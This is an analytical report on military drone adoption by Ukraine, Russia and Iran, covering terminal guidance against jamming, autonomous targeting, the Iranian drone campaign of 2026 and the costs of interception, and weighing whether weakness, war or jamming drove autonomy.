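Jamming was one of the main reasons for the failures. Russian troops put portable jammers beside valuable equipment to drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, and run larger jammers off powerful generators to disrupt drones over a much wider area. A pilot could fly an FPV drone for several kilometres and lose it in the last few seconds before it reached the tank.

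Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers also often disrupted Ukrainian drones flying in the same airspace. Hills and buildings blocked signals too. The video could reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and a lorry moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 22 to 33 metres in that time.

Terminal guidance solves several of these problems. Manufacturers described the VGI-9 to Bondar as one of the most widely used versions. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while watching its video feed. If jamming interrupts the link, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. Once the pilot sees a target and locks on to it, the software flies the drone the rest of the way. If the link is still working, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot in the armour, but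 the drone no longer needs the link to reach the target.

The method works because the pilot chooses the target before the jamming starts. Some Ukrainian software can lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside a portable jammer's range. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour then crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds.

Terminal guidance was not practical on small, cheap drones until 2024. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) dates the first reports of Ukrainian drones with working terminal guidance to that autumn. Developers retrained free, public computer-vision models on footage from the front, sometimes for one sector or one type of drone. The defence ministry lets approved companies train their software on its large collection of labelled footage, but the footage stays on government computers.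 The ministry's team checks the results on a separate set of images that includes camouflaged tanks and tanks under anti-drone nets.

No army at peace has footage like this. The war therefore gave Ukraine both a reason to want the software and much of what it needed to build it, which makes the effect of war harder to separate from the effect of weakness.

### How much terminal guidance improved the odds

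According to the CSIS study, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Crews could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures do not come from a controlled trial. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed with them, but companies benefit from high figures. Crews may also have saved the guided drones for good weather and large targets, or the best units may have received them first. A hit meant landing within what operators called a reasonable radius, so a drone could hit a tank without destroying it.

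The study's figures are also imprecise. It describes the gain in hit rate as three to four times, but a rise from 20 to 70 per cent is 3.5-fold and a rise from 10 to 80 per cent is eightfold. A highly skilled pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time would gain less than twofold. The software helps weak pilots most, and they can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. For an army that keeps losing trained people, this may matter as much as the average hit rate.

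Even if the study greatly exaggerates the gain, the software is worth buying. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told Bondar that its guidance module cost around $50 to $100. Suppose that a drone costs $500, that a module adds $75, and that hit rates rise from 15 to 75 per cent:

cost per hit without guidance = $500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,330

cost per hit with guidance = $575 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $770

At these prices, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Buying it is therefore little evidence of weakness, because a rich army should want it too. In Liu's model, both players likewise want the new option when it is much better.

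### What became of the plan for half

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted for that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. People have since repeated the rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent as Ukraine's plan, but Ukraine had announced no target.

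Breaking Defense's estimate that a million guided drones would easily bring a twelvefold increase in killing power is too high. If half the drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the other half 15 per cent, the average is 45 per cent, about three times the old rate. To multiply the number of hits by twelve, Ukraine would also have needed four times as many drones.

No public count seems to show whether Ukraine reached half. By mid-2026, CSIS described target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine, so the software had spread well beyond the first 10,000 drones. Fibre-optic drones, another answer to jamming, spread at the same time. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they rose from about a fifth of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses to 70 per cent. At most three in ten of the Guard's drones then still depended on a radio link, the problem that terminal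 guidance was meant to solve.

The popularity of fibre-optic drones also suggests that Ukrainian units wanted drones that would still work under jamming, and adopted autonomy where it was the better way to get them. A fibre-optic cable keeps a pilot in control until impact, so it saves no labour and adds no autonomy. If the units had wanted autonomy chiefly to replace scarce pilots, they would have had little reason to choose a cable.

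Ukraine used more and more drones of every kind. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that drones accounted for over 95 per cent of strikes and called for an "Army of Robots", according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). CSIS gives a lower estimate of roughly 80 per cent of strike missions. Fedorov had run the ministry that buys the drones, and a count of successful strikes would also differ from a count of missions. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

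The effect of the shortage of soldiers is easier to see in the use of ground robots than in the use of aerial drones. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that survived drove back. By 2026 robots were doing more routine work on a much larger scale. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* gives the defence ministry's count of over 203,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026, or about 600 a day if the count runs to the end of November. Both the ministry and UNITED24, a government-backed outlet, have reasons to publicise a large number, and a "mission" could be short.

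These robots take over some of the most dangerous jobs at the front, since enemy drones attack the vehicles and stretcher parties that move behind it. But people drove the robots at Lyptsi by remote control, and Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to give ground vehicles autonomous navigation. A shortage of soldiers can thus lead an army to adopt uncrewed machines that are not autonomous.

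### Russia's Lancets and Gerans

Russia entered the war with more guns, aircraft and missiles than Ukraine, but it still turned to drones early. Its best-known weapon at the front was the Lancet, a small loitering munition that its maker, ZALA, first showed in 2019. A separate reconnaissance drone finds a target and passes on its position, and the Lancet then flies there and dives on it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026), an article in the US Army War College's journal, puts the Lancet's price at $30,000 to $35,000. Online trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, many of them on artillery, radars and air-defence launchers worth millions of dollars.

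Russia, the stronger side, was also the first to try terminal guidance. It gave the Lancet software to steer its own final approach, but had apparently abandoned the feature by early 2024, before Ukraine had a version that worked on small drones. ZALA has since added machine vision to a companion reconnaissance drone, the Z-16E, which can detect and identify a target and follow it automatically.

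Russia uses Geran drones, which are derived from Iran's Shahed, for long-range attacks. In October 2025 it fired about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, or nearly 24 drones per missile. A richer state can prefer large numbers of cheap weapons even when it also has expensive ones.

The Gerans became more autonomous as Ukraine's defences changed. The basic drone follows satellite navigation to fixed coordinates, so Ukraine jammed the satellite signals. Russia then used versions that an operator could steer by radio, and Ukraine jammed the radio link too. In December 2024, Ukrainian military sources said Russia had begun to fit AI to Shahed-136 drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia’s plan to build autonomous drone swarms*. In the spring of 2025, T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* described Russian one-way attack drones that navigated with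 cameras and AI, which jammers can't affect.

Russia also made the drones faster. Jet-powered Gerans are harder for Ukraine's cheap interceptors to catch. Ukraine reported shooting down 55 per cent of them in September 2026 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*), whereas roughly nine in ten of the slower Shaheds failed to arrive in late 2024. If both figures are right, a jet drone is more than four times as likely to get through. Zelensky said that internal Russian documents showed $12 billion of planned spending on jet drones and loitering munitions for 2027. He had reason to stress the threat because Ukraine was asking its allies for air defence. If the sum is accurate, it is about 6 per cent of Russia's total military spending in 2025.

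### Volunteers, ministries and American chips

Both states reorganised their armed forces around drones. Ukraine created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. Russia announced one with the same name at the end of that year and formed it in 2025.

In both countries, though, many designs came from outside the armed forces. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) draws on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels where engineers and volunteers discuss their work, checked against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The Molniya, a simple strike drone, began with volunteers in garages. The state paid to standardise and mass-produce it only after it had worked in combat. Private drone schools teach soldiers to use new models faster than official courses do, and pass complaints back to the engineers.

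Russia's official AI plans focus on rivals other than Ukraine. Its national AI strategy dates from 2019, and a February 2024 revision names the United States and China as the leaders in the field. Russia adapts models that others have released, including Llama from the United States and Qwen from China, instead of trying to match the leaders' most advanced models. This resembles an offset by a weaker state, because Russia is competing on different terms with countries that have far more computing power. But the strategy predates the full-scale invasion by more than two years, and Russian drones that could find their own targets appeared only after Ukraine's jamming had made them useful.

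Russia's V2U has gone furthest toward full autonomy. When Ukrainian specialists took captured V2Us apart, they found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. This is stronger evidence than most reports of autonomy offer, because without a radio link nobody could have chosen a target for the drone after launch. A computer alone shows only that a drone might be able to choose one. Ukrainian observers also report that V2Us pick targets independently and recognise each other in flight by painted markings. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, a sensible caution given that the technical evidence comes from Ukraine. She also notes that Russia has kept using and revising the V2U even though the drone has killed civilians.

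Russia builds these drones largely from foreign electronics. Bondar examined data on 705 components that could support AI in Russian drones, including processors, memory and sensors. Companies based in the United States made 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 per cent of the total. Most were ordinary commercial parts with civilian uses, which are hard to block with sanctions. The shares are approximate because the sample depends on which drones fell in recoverable condition.

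Sanctions are supposed to deny Russia technology it could otherwise afford. Judging by the parts in its drones, the sanctions seem to have raised prices and caused delays more than they have cut off supply, at least for small computers. Ukraine has had supply trouble too, because China has banned sales of key drone parts to it.

### The drones over Kyiv on 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones against Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight. They killed nine people and injured 47, according to the city's mayor, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. In NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Zelensky on military technology, said Kyiv has one system that jams satellite navigation and another that jams radio control. With both cut off, he said, the drones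 relied on their own guidance and were hitting more or less anywhere.

If he is right, the drones counted as autonomous weapons, unlike a Geran sent to fixed coordinates. But his account leaves open what the software was doing. He said a drone that has lost its operator normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different program on 2 December. If that program compared buildings with a stored list of targets and chose badly, it was selecting targets, but if it made the drone dive on whatever was below it when the link failed, it was hardly selecting anything.

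Ukrainian officials also disagree about how random the attacks were. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, quotes Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, as accusing Russia of openly targeting the embassies of Ukraine's partners. A single drone can't both be aimed at an embassy and hit at random, but an attack by 29 drones could include both kinds of strike. Both officials have an interest in their version. Beskrestnov's also explains why drones fell on apartment buildings despite a jamming system that he says protects the capital.

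According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia began developing these guidance systems in 2023, and they run on cheap, widely available hardware such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. A state doesn't need great wealth or an advanced chip industry to build such a system, and the stronger side in a war can build one too.

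Russia's choice of daylight is puzzling, because these drones are more effective at night. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst whom Kryzhanivska quotes, thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a testing range for camera guidance and collecting the results from videos residents post online. He counts 60 to 65 jet drones sent against the city in 48 hours. Other analysts offer a political reason. Oleksiy Melnyk of the Razumkov Centre, a Kyiv think tank, told the *Financial Times* that Moscow had turned to attacking civilians since late summer because its army was not advancing. On that account, Russia would still be looking for another way to win because its larger budget was not bringing victory.

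### Does constraint breed lethality?

Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, argues most directly that hardship produces effective weapons. He compares how Western countries, Russia and China adopt military AI. Western procurement aims at compliance, with long testing, certification and oversight, and typically takes five to ten years. Russia sends weapons to the front early and fixes them there, so ZALA's engineers can respond to complaints about the Lancet within weeks. China, he thinks, combines advanced industry with fast decisions. Sanctions and combat forced Russia to value speed, low cost and volume, and Ruzic argues that this produced more lethal results than the abundance that lets Western armies wait for perfection.

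His best-known number is a 77.7 per cent hit rate for the Lancet, which he describes as a Russian claim. He got it from a report on the defence news site Army Recognition, which used the same count of about 2,800 strikes. Such counts depend on published videos, mostly from the Russian side, and soldiers are more likely to film and post hits than misses.

Missing videos could greatly inflate the reported hit rate. A rate of 77.7 per cent on 2,800 strikes implies about 2,176 hits. If Russian crews had launched another 2,000 Lancets that missed and never appeared online, the true rate would be 2,176 ÷ 4,800, or about 45 per cent. Ukrainian interviewees put the hit rate of their own guided drones at 70 to 80 per cent, and the similarity may not be a coincidence. Both figures flatter the side that produced them, and no independent source has measured either.

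Ruzic's argument about cost still holds after this correction. At a price of $32,500, each hit costs about $42,000 if the Lancet hits 77.7 per cent of the time and about $72,000 if it hits 45 per cent of the time. Both are far less than the several million dollars a self-propelled gun is worth. His argument about comparative lethality is less well supported, because he gives no hit rate for a Western weapon in the same war. His only cost comparison is hypothetical: a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one costs a tenth as much. This assumes that the munition never misses. The comparison also depends on how long the Reaper survives, since one that destroyed 1,000 targets would cost the same per target as the munition.

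The Lancet is an awkward example of constraint for other reasons. ZALA unveiled it in 2019, before the heaviest sanctions, although production and upgrades sped up after 2022. It also depends on Western parts, including smuggled Nvidia computer modules. Ruzic himself says that production and quality suffer when Western governments intercept such parts. In that respect, the Lancet succeeded because Russia got around a constraint.

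Ruzic warns that scarcity can also make an army worse if it cuts off essential technology or talent, and he distinguishes scarcity from the pressures of combat that force an army to move quickly. He also thinks China has made the same choices without being poor, and that Ukraine's system depends on a threat to its existence, which other countries can't reproduce without a comparable war. With these qualifications, his argument is mainly about war and institutions, and it gives little support to the idea that having a smaller budget than a rival makes a state bet on autonomy.

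Britain's record fits that reading. Its drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, though no sanctions forced the increase. Britain had a partner at war that could use the drones and report back on them.

### Weakness, war or jamming

If weakness were the main cause, Ukraine should have led at each stage and Russia should have followed. The actual order was mixed.

| Step | Ukraine | Russia | Who was ahead |
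|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of long-range one-way drones | About 300 made a day by August 2026 | Launching Shaheds by autumn 2022 | Russia |
| FPV drones by the million | More than 1.5 million made in 2024 | Followed on a similar scale | Ukraine |
| Terminal guidance | Working on small drones from autumn 2024 | Tried on the Lancet, then apparently dropped | Russia tried it first, Ukraine made it work on cheap drones |
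| A separate drone branch | 2024 | 2025 | Ukraine |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Operators still approve strikes | V2U, and probably some Gerans | Russia |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because Russia, the richer side, has gone further in letting weapons choose their own targets. Ukraine has kept people in charge of decisions to strike, at least officially, and it depends on allies who care about this. Russia faces fewer such limits. A state's willingness to accept mistakes may influence how much autonomy it gives its weapons more than its budget does.

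War is a better explanation, because both sides turned to cheap drones once the fighting used up their older weapons, and Ukraine had bought few of these drones before 2022. But war alone doesn't explain why an army would want autonomy. Most drones on both sides still have pilots, who would be enough if their links to the drones always worked.

Jamming explains the last step best, because autonomy tends to appear where there is jamming and not elsewhere. To reach targets deep in Russia, for example, Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip about 60 kilometres wide along the border, where Russia jams heavily. They follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints, and some locate themselves by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route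 this way. If Ukraine wanted autonomy for its own sake, it would want it most in the final dive, but a person mostly steers the last approach, even when the refinery is over 1,250 kilometres away.

Fibre-optic drones are further evidence of this, since troops who have a cable that nobody can jam don't need terminal guidance to get through. The experience of Skydio, an American drone company, also supports it. Skydio's X2 followed American military requirements from the early 2010s, when American troops were fighting enemies with little ability to jam. In Ukraine in 2022 the X2 kept losing its link, and Skydio's reputation there suffered. Although America's wealth had not changed, the company made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and then produced a drone that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

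Weakness still matters as an indirect cause. Ukraine's shortage of shells helped to fill the front with FPV drones, which gave Russia a reason to jam them, and the jamming made terminal guidance worth having. Over Kyiv, Ukraine's weakness instead encouraged autonomy on the richer side. Beskrestnov pointed out that Ukraine makes all its own jammers but imports the missiles that can reliably shoot Shaheds down. A lack of these missiles pushed Ukraine towards jamming, which gave Russia its reason to let drones find their own targets.

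## Iran's one-way attack drones against richer opponents

Iran built its drone force mostly in peacetime, so war alone explains it less well than it explains Ukraine's. Iran spent about $7.4 billion on its military in 2025, less than a hundredth of what the United States spent. Israel and Saudi Arabia each spend several times as much as Iran.

### Weapons for a country that couldn't replace its air force

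In the 1970s Iran's last shah spent oil money on American fighter jets. The United States stopped supplying aircraft and spare parts after the 1979 revolution, and Iraq invaded the following year. During the eight-year war, Iran lost aircraft that it couldn't replace. When Iraq fired missiles at its cities, Iran retaliated with Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Libya and North Korea. It also flew its first small drones over Iraqi lines to take photographs. According to Kasapoğlu's *Between Attrition and Adaptation*, Iran's preference for offsetting its weakness with missile salvos comes from this war.

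From 2010 to 2020, a United Nations embargo barred countries from selling Iran combat aircraft, but Iran could make its own missiles and drones. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) describes these industries as central to Iran's strategy for offsetting the conventional superiority of Israel and the United States.

Iran's motive matches the hypothesis, but the cause of its turn to drones is harder to establish, because Iran was both poorer than its rivals and cut off from foreign weapons. The shah's Iran was also far weaker than its Soviet neighbour, yet it bought conventional aircraft because it had access to them. This suggests that the later lack of access mattered a great deal, although the shah did not have the option of cheap precision drones.

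The Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead in its nose, and crews can launch it from a rack on a lorry. Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* gives its range as up to 2,000 kilometres and its price as $20,000 to $50,000.

A weaker state can also earn money by selling the drones it uses to offset stronger rivals, and Russia became Iran's main foreign customer. According to figures from the research group C4ADS in South Asia Times, Russia acquired about 6,000 drones and the technology to make them for $1.75 billion in November 2022. That is about $290,000 per drone, nearly six times the highest estimate of the production cost, though the price included the technology. The total equals nearly a quarter of Iran's military spending in 2025.

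Russia went on to make its own version of the Iranian drone, the Geran, and now seems to be supplying drones to Iran too. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes debris in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that had Russian factory markings and a Russian anti-jamming antenna. Iran may therefore have fired a Russian copy of its own drone. Lamson and Notte (2025), in *The Pendulum Swings Back*, call the defence relationship between the two countries "increasingly asymmetric".

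### Forty days of drones and missiles

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them.

Drones made up about 71 per cent of the strikes on the Gulf states from 1 to 8 March, according to a CSIS count based on defence ministry reports and open sources. The UAE alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, together about 55 per cent of all the strikes counted. Drones made up about 85 per cent of the strikes on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where Iran attacked businesses and oil facilities as well as bases. In Qatar, which hosts a large American air base, 68 per cent of the strikes were missiles. CSIS infers that Iran used drones for steady, cheap pressure and missiles where speed mattered more.

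The first day of the count was the heaviest, with 867 drones and 339 missiles. After that, the combined daily total stayed between 190 and 392. This drop came overnight, too soon for the bombing of drone factories to explain it. Iran may have planned one large opening salvo, or the bombing may have hit its launchers and crews.

The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* estimates that Iran and its allied militias launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones up to the ceasefire of 7 April, 85 to 90 per cent of them in the first two to three weeks. The UAE had faced 2,210 drones by the ceasefire. Comparing this total with the CSIS count gives about 178 drones a day against the UAE in the first eight days and about 26 a day in the next thirty. American commanders reported that Iran's launch rate fell by more than 90 per cent, but around 137 drones still flew on the day of the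 ceasefire.

Defenders intercepted about 90 per cent of the drones, so roughly 440 got through. Kasapoğlu counts more than 2,000 Iranian ballistic missiles launched in the recent fighting, of which nearly 170, or about 8 per cent, got past the defences and hit their targets. A cheap drone was about as likely to get through as a ballistic missile, which flies much faster and carries a far larger warhead.

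### The attacks Iran failed to prevent

Iran's drones and missiles did not deter Israel from attacking in June 2025, or Israel and the United States from attacking together eight months later. The first war may even have made the second more likely, because an attacker could reasonably have concluded from it that Iran's retaliation was bearable. Kasapoğlu reports that Iran fired over 570 ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 drones during the twelve days of the first war, and that fewer than 50 missiles hit bases, populated areas or infrastructure.

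Iran did much more damage in 2026 partly because its targets were closer. A Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so it takes more than five hours to reach Israel, which gives defenders time to send fighters after it. Many targets in the Gulf are only 100 to 300 kilometres from Iranian launch sites, a flight of roughly 30 to 100 minutes.

Deterrence may have worked better once the war had shown what Iran could do. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July, and the United States bombed Iran for 13 nights before stopping abruptly. Reuters' *After Trump Pauses Bombing, Iran Signals It Will Halt Strikes as Well* (2026) quotes a senior Iranian official promising to hold fire for as long as the Americans did. According to Ynet, American officials had warned before the pause that their forces couldn't keep using interceptors and precision weapons at that rate for long. Vice-President JD Vance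 also reportedly had doubts about a wider war, so the strain on weapons stocks was probably not the only reason for the pause.

Both sides launched attacks during the pause. American forces hit launchers on an Iranian island on 30 August, and Iran responded by firing at bases in Jordan. In October Trump promised not to attack before the November elections, which suggests a domestic motive for restraint.

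Rinder and Tabatabai (2026), in *Will the War Change Iran's Way of War?*, write that Iran designed its military to survive an American intervention and harm states in the region. This strategy can still be useful after deterrence fails, but a state that relies on it has to absorb the attack first. Iran lost its leader and many of his senior advisers on the first day of the war.

### The bill for the defenders

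Horowitz and Kahn estimate that stopping a drone like the Shahed often costs between five and one hundred times as much as launching it, depending on which weapon the defender fires. They assume that each drone costs $35,000 and that the defender fires one shot at each.

| Defensive weapon | Price per shot | Defender's cost per dollar of drone | One shot at each of 4,400 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
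| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | $114 | $17.6 billion |
| Coyote, a small American interceptor | $125,000 | $3.57 | $550 million |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000 to $4,000 | $0.06 to $0.11 | $9 million to $18 million |

The Patriot row can't be typical of how defenders stopped the drones. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, so 4,400 would be more than seven years' output, and the defenders also needed Patriots against ballistic missiles. They must have stopped most of the drones with cheaper missiles, guns, aircraft or jamming.

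Even the worst ratio of interception cost to drone cost would not have bankrupted the United States. At $35,000 each, 4,400 drones cost Iran about $154 million, or 2 per cent of its military spending in 2025. If the United States had spent $100 to stop each dollar's worth of drones, it would have spent about $15 billion, or 1.6 per cent of its military spending. Iran would need a ratio of about 130 to 1 to exhaust the American military budget before its own.

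Iran did more harm to interceptor stocks. President Zelensky said that the war in the Middle East used more Patriot missiles in three days than Ukraine had used since 2022. Horowitz and Kahn warned that Gulf states could run short within days and the United States might have to draw on stocks it kept to deter China. Ballistic missiles, rather than drones, caused much of this drain.

Some drones that got through did serious damage. One killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, the deadliest strike on American troops in the war (Andrews and Shawkat, 2026, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). Others destroyed American radars. As the war went on, the Washington Institute reports, Iran shifted its strikes from landmarks such as high-rise buildings to airports, fuel stores, ports and parked military aircraft. Intercepted drones could also cause damage. On 3 March, debris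 from one started a fire in the oil zone at Fujairah in the UAE.

The largest costs came from disrupted trade. Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026) notes that a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, in peacetime. Iran's attacks stopped most commercial shipping there, and its drones and missiles together cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 per cent. Russia launched more than 10,000 similar drones at Ukraine over nearly the same period and lost about the same proportion to air defences, but had far less effect on the world economy. The French captain Grivel wanted to use a similar method against Britain in 1869, attacking its merchant ships until insurers stopped insuring them.

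Iran used missiles and mines as well as drones to close the strait, and the closure is incomplete. On 4 December 2026 Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while tankers were still coming under attack. But American forces say they have guided more than 4,000 commercial ships, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil, out of the Gulf in recent months (Andrews and Shawkat, 2026, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). The American blockade of Iran has turned back or diverted at least 163 ships.

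Iran's bargaining position improved for a time. Axios' *Trump settles for Iran deal that falls short of his promises* (2026) describes a June memorandum that offered Iran waivers to sell oil while talks continued and set no limits on its ballistic missiles. Trump had long insisted that any deal must cover the missiles. The fighting resumed within weeks, so Iran gained little that lasted.

### What the bombing destroyed

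One-way attack drones can punish an attacker but can't keep its aircraft out of the sky. Iran's drones did not protect its other forces or the factories that built the drones. American and Israeli aircraft soon operated freely over much of the country. They sank nearly all of Iran's larger warships, damaged its shipyards, and hit more than 80 per cent of the facilities that made missiles and solid-fuel rocket motors.

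The drone force was harder to destroy because its crews spread out and hid drones in tunnels, industrial sites and rough terrain. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* cites American assessments that Iran kept 40 per cent of its drones and 70 per cent of its missiles. If Iran fired all of the missing 60 per cent of its drones, the 4,400 launches imply an arsenal of about 7,300 at the start and 2,900 at the end. This estimate is rough because allied militias launched some of the drones and bombing destroyed others on the ground.

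American officials have given very different accounts of the damage. In April the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the campaign had made Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". Weeks later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on intelligence assessments that undercut this claim. In June Trump told NBC that most of the drone factories were gone but that the Iranians "still have capacity", according to PBS News. In July an Iranian official boasted that drone production had tripled, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran boasts tripled drone production as faction reportedly opposes US deal*, though Iranian officials have their own reasons to exaggerate.

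Analysts still disagreed in the autumn about how well Iran's drone production had survived. The Washington Institute's *How Iran Might Rebuild Its Devastated Military*, from September, cites the American assessment that strikes hit nearly all known above-ground factories for one-way attack drones and their main components. It also reports Iranian claims that underground factories are still working. It says Iran has several thousand drones and is buying complete ones abroad.

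In an October article in War on the Rocks, former CIA analyst Lamson counted more than 20 drone-industry sites among the targets and judged the damage severe. Lamson thinks Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of new missiles and drones from finished parts stored before the war. Iran would have to rebuild its industry to make new parts in quantity.

Four days later, Bloomberg reported that Iran had preserved its missile and drone factories and was refilling its stockpiles. The report, summarised in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026), relied on unnamed officials familiar with Western intelligence. The White House rejected it.

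Some of this disagreement comes from confusing assembly with production. If Iran had stored parts for 3,000 drones and assembled 500 a month, an observer would see a steady flow of new drones for six months, as if the factories were intact, and then the flow would stop. Evidence from October therefore can't rule out Lamson's account.

The most specific evidence also concerns missiles. *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* (Davidov, 2026) describes a later Bloomberg report that estimated Iran's capacity at about 50 ballistic missiles a month, roughly half the pre-war level. On drones, it cites only Lamson's remark that thousands of Shahed-type weapons could remain.

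Iran's drone production should recover faster than its missile production. Solid-fuel missiles need large industrial mixers that are hard to replace. An analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington told Deccan Herald that a Shahed needs bent aluminium, some 3D-printed parts and a basic motorcycle engine. Outsiders therefore struggle to trace where Iran makes it. Leaked documents from an Iranian defence company allege that every drone plant has two replacement sites.

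Another leak, from a Russian delegation's visit in November 2022, put Iran's annual capacity at about 5,000 Shahed engines but only 500 airframes. At that rate, the 4,400 drones launched in 2026 would take almost nine years to build, so either production grew greatly or the figure was too low. An Iranian general has claimed that production increased tenfold after the war of June 2025. This is more plausible than it sounds, because ten times as many airframes would only match the reported engine capacity.

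The need for imported parts is the main constraint on Iran's drone production. Nadimi (2026) estimates in *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 2)* that Chinese firms supply over 60 per cent of the electronics in the Shahed family, though they may be reselling Western-made chips. Much of Iran's trade in such goods used to pass through the UAE, so Iran attacked one of its own supply routes when it fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country.

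In May, Nadimi expected Iran to be able to sustain mass drone salvos again in roughly six to twelve months if nobody disrupted its suppliers. Counting from the April ceasefire, the earliest date in that range was October. Only another long campaign would show whether the estimate was right.

### Interceptors and an American Shahed

The United States, which has the world's richest military, asked Ukraine for help against Iran's one-way attack drones. Ukraine made over 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to its officials, and its forces were receiving almost 950 a day that December. If 60 per cent of interceptors succeeded, 950 would stop about 570 drones. That would have been enough for every day of Iran's first week of attacks except the first, when about 1,450 interceptors would have been needed.

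This calculation assumes that the interceptors were already near the targets, with trained crews and a sensor network like Ukraine's, which the Gulf states did not have. The Washington Institute thinks the Gulf states are now moving towards cheaper, layered defences that draw on Ukrainian experience. If they succeed, a second campaign like the one in March 2026 would cost them much less.

The United States also reverse-engineered the Shahed-136 to produce LUCAS ("low-cost unmanned combat attack system"), which the Pentagon took through procurement in 18 months. LUCAS reached American forces in the Middle East in December 2025 and was first used in combat in the opening wave of attacks on Iran. Wired-Gov's *Clear Warning* calls the conflict the first major war between states in which both sides used such weapons from the start.

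The United States had its own version of the Shahed a little over three years after Russia began firing the drones at Ukraine. Copying the drone didn't cancel Iran's advantage, because American aircraft could already bomb Iran, but the United States and its partners lacked a cheap way to protect airports, ports and tankers.

Spending on these weapons is consistent with the hypothesis. Horowitz and Kahn estimated in March that the United States spent less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding all cheap precision weapons. Replacing the 4,400 drones alone would take about 2 per cent of Iran's defence budget. The comparison is rough because Iran funds part of its military outside the official budget, so its actual share would be lower.

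### Coordinates, cables and mines

Very little of Iran's campaign depended on software that chooses targets. Shaheds use satellite navigation and motion sensors to reach stored coordinates, according to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The Russian antenna found in the UAE debris would help a drone keep its satellite signal under jamming, but a person would still have chosen its destination. CSIS found that Iran used several types of drone, including the faster, jet-powered Shahed-238, but reported no sign that any selected its own target.

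Fixed coordinates were enough because most of the targets in the Gulf were large, stationary sites such as refineries, runways and radar stations, and satellite images show exactly where they are. Fixed coordinates don't work against a moving ship. A Shahed takes about 17 minutes to fly 50 kilometres, and a tanker travelling at 12 knots moves over 6 kilometres in that time. To hit it, an attacker needs a pilot, a sensor that can follow the ship, or a different weapon.

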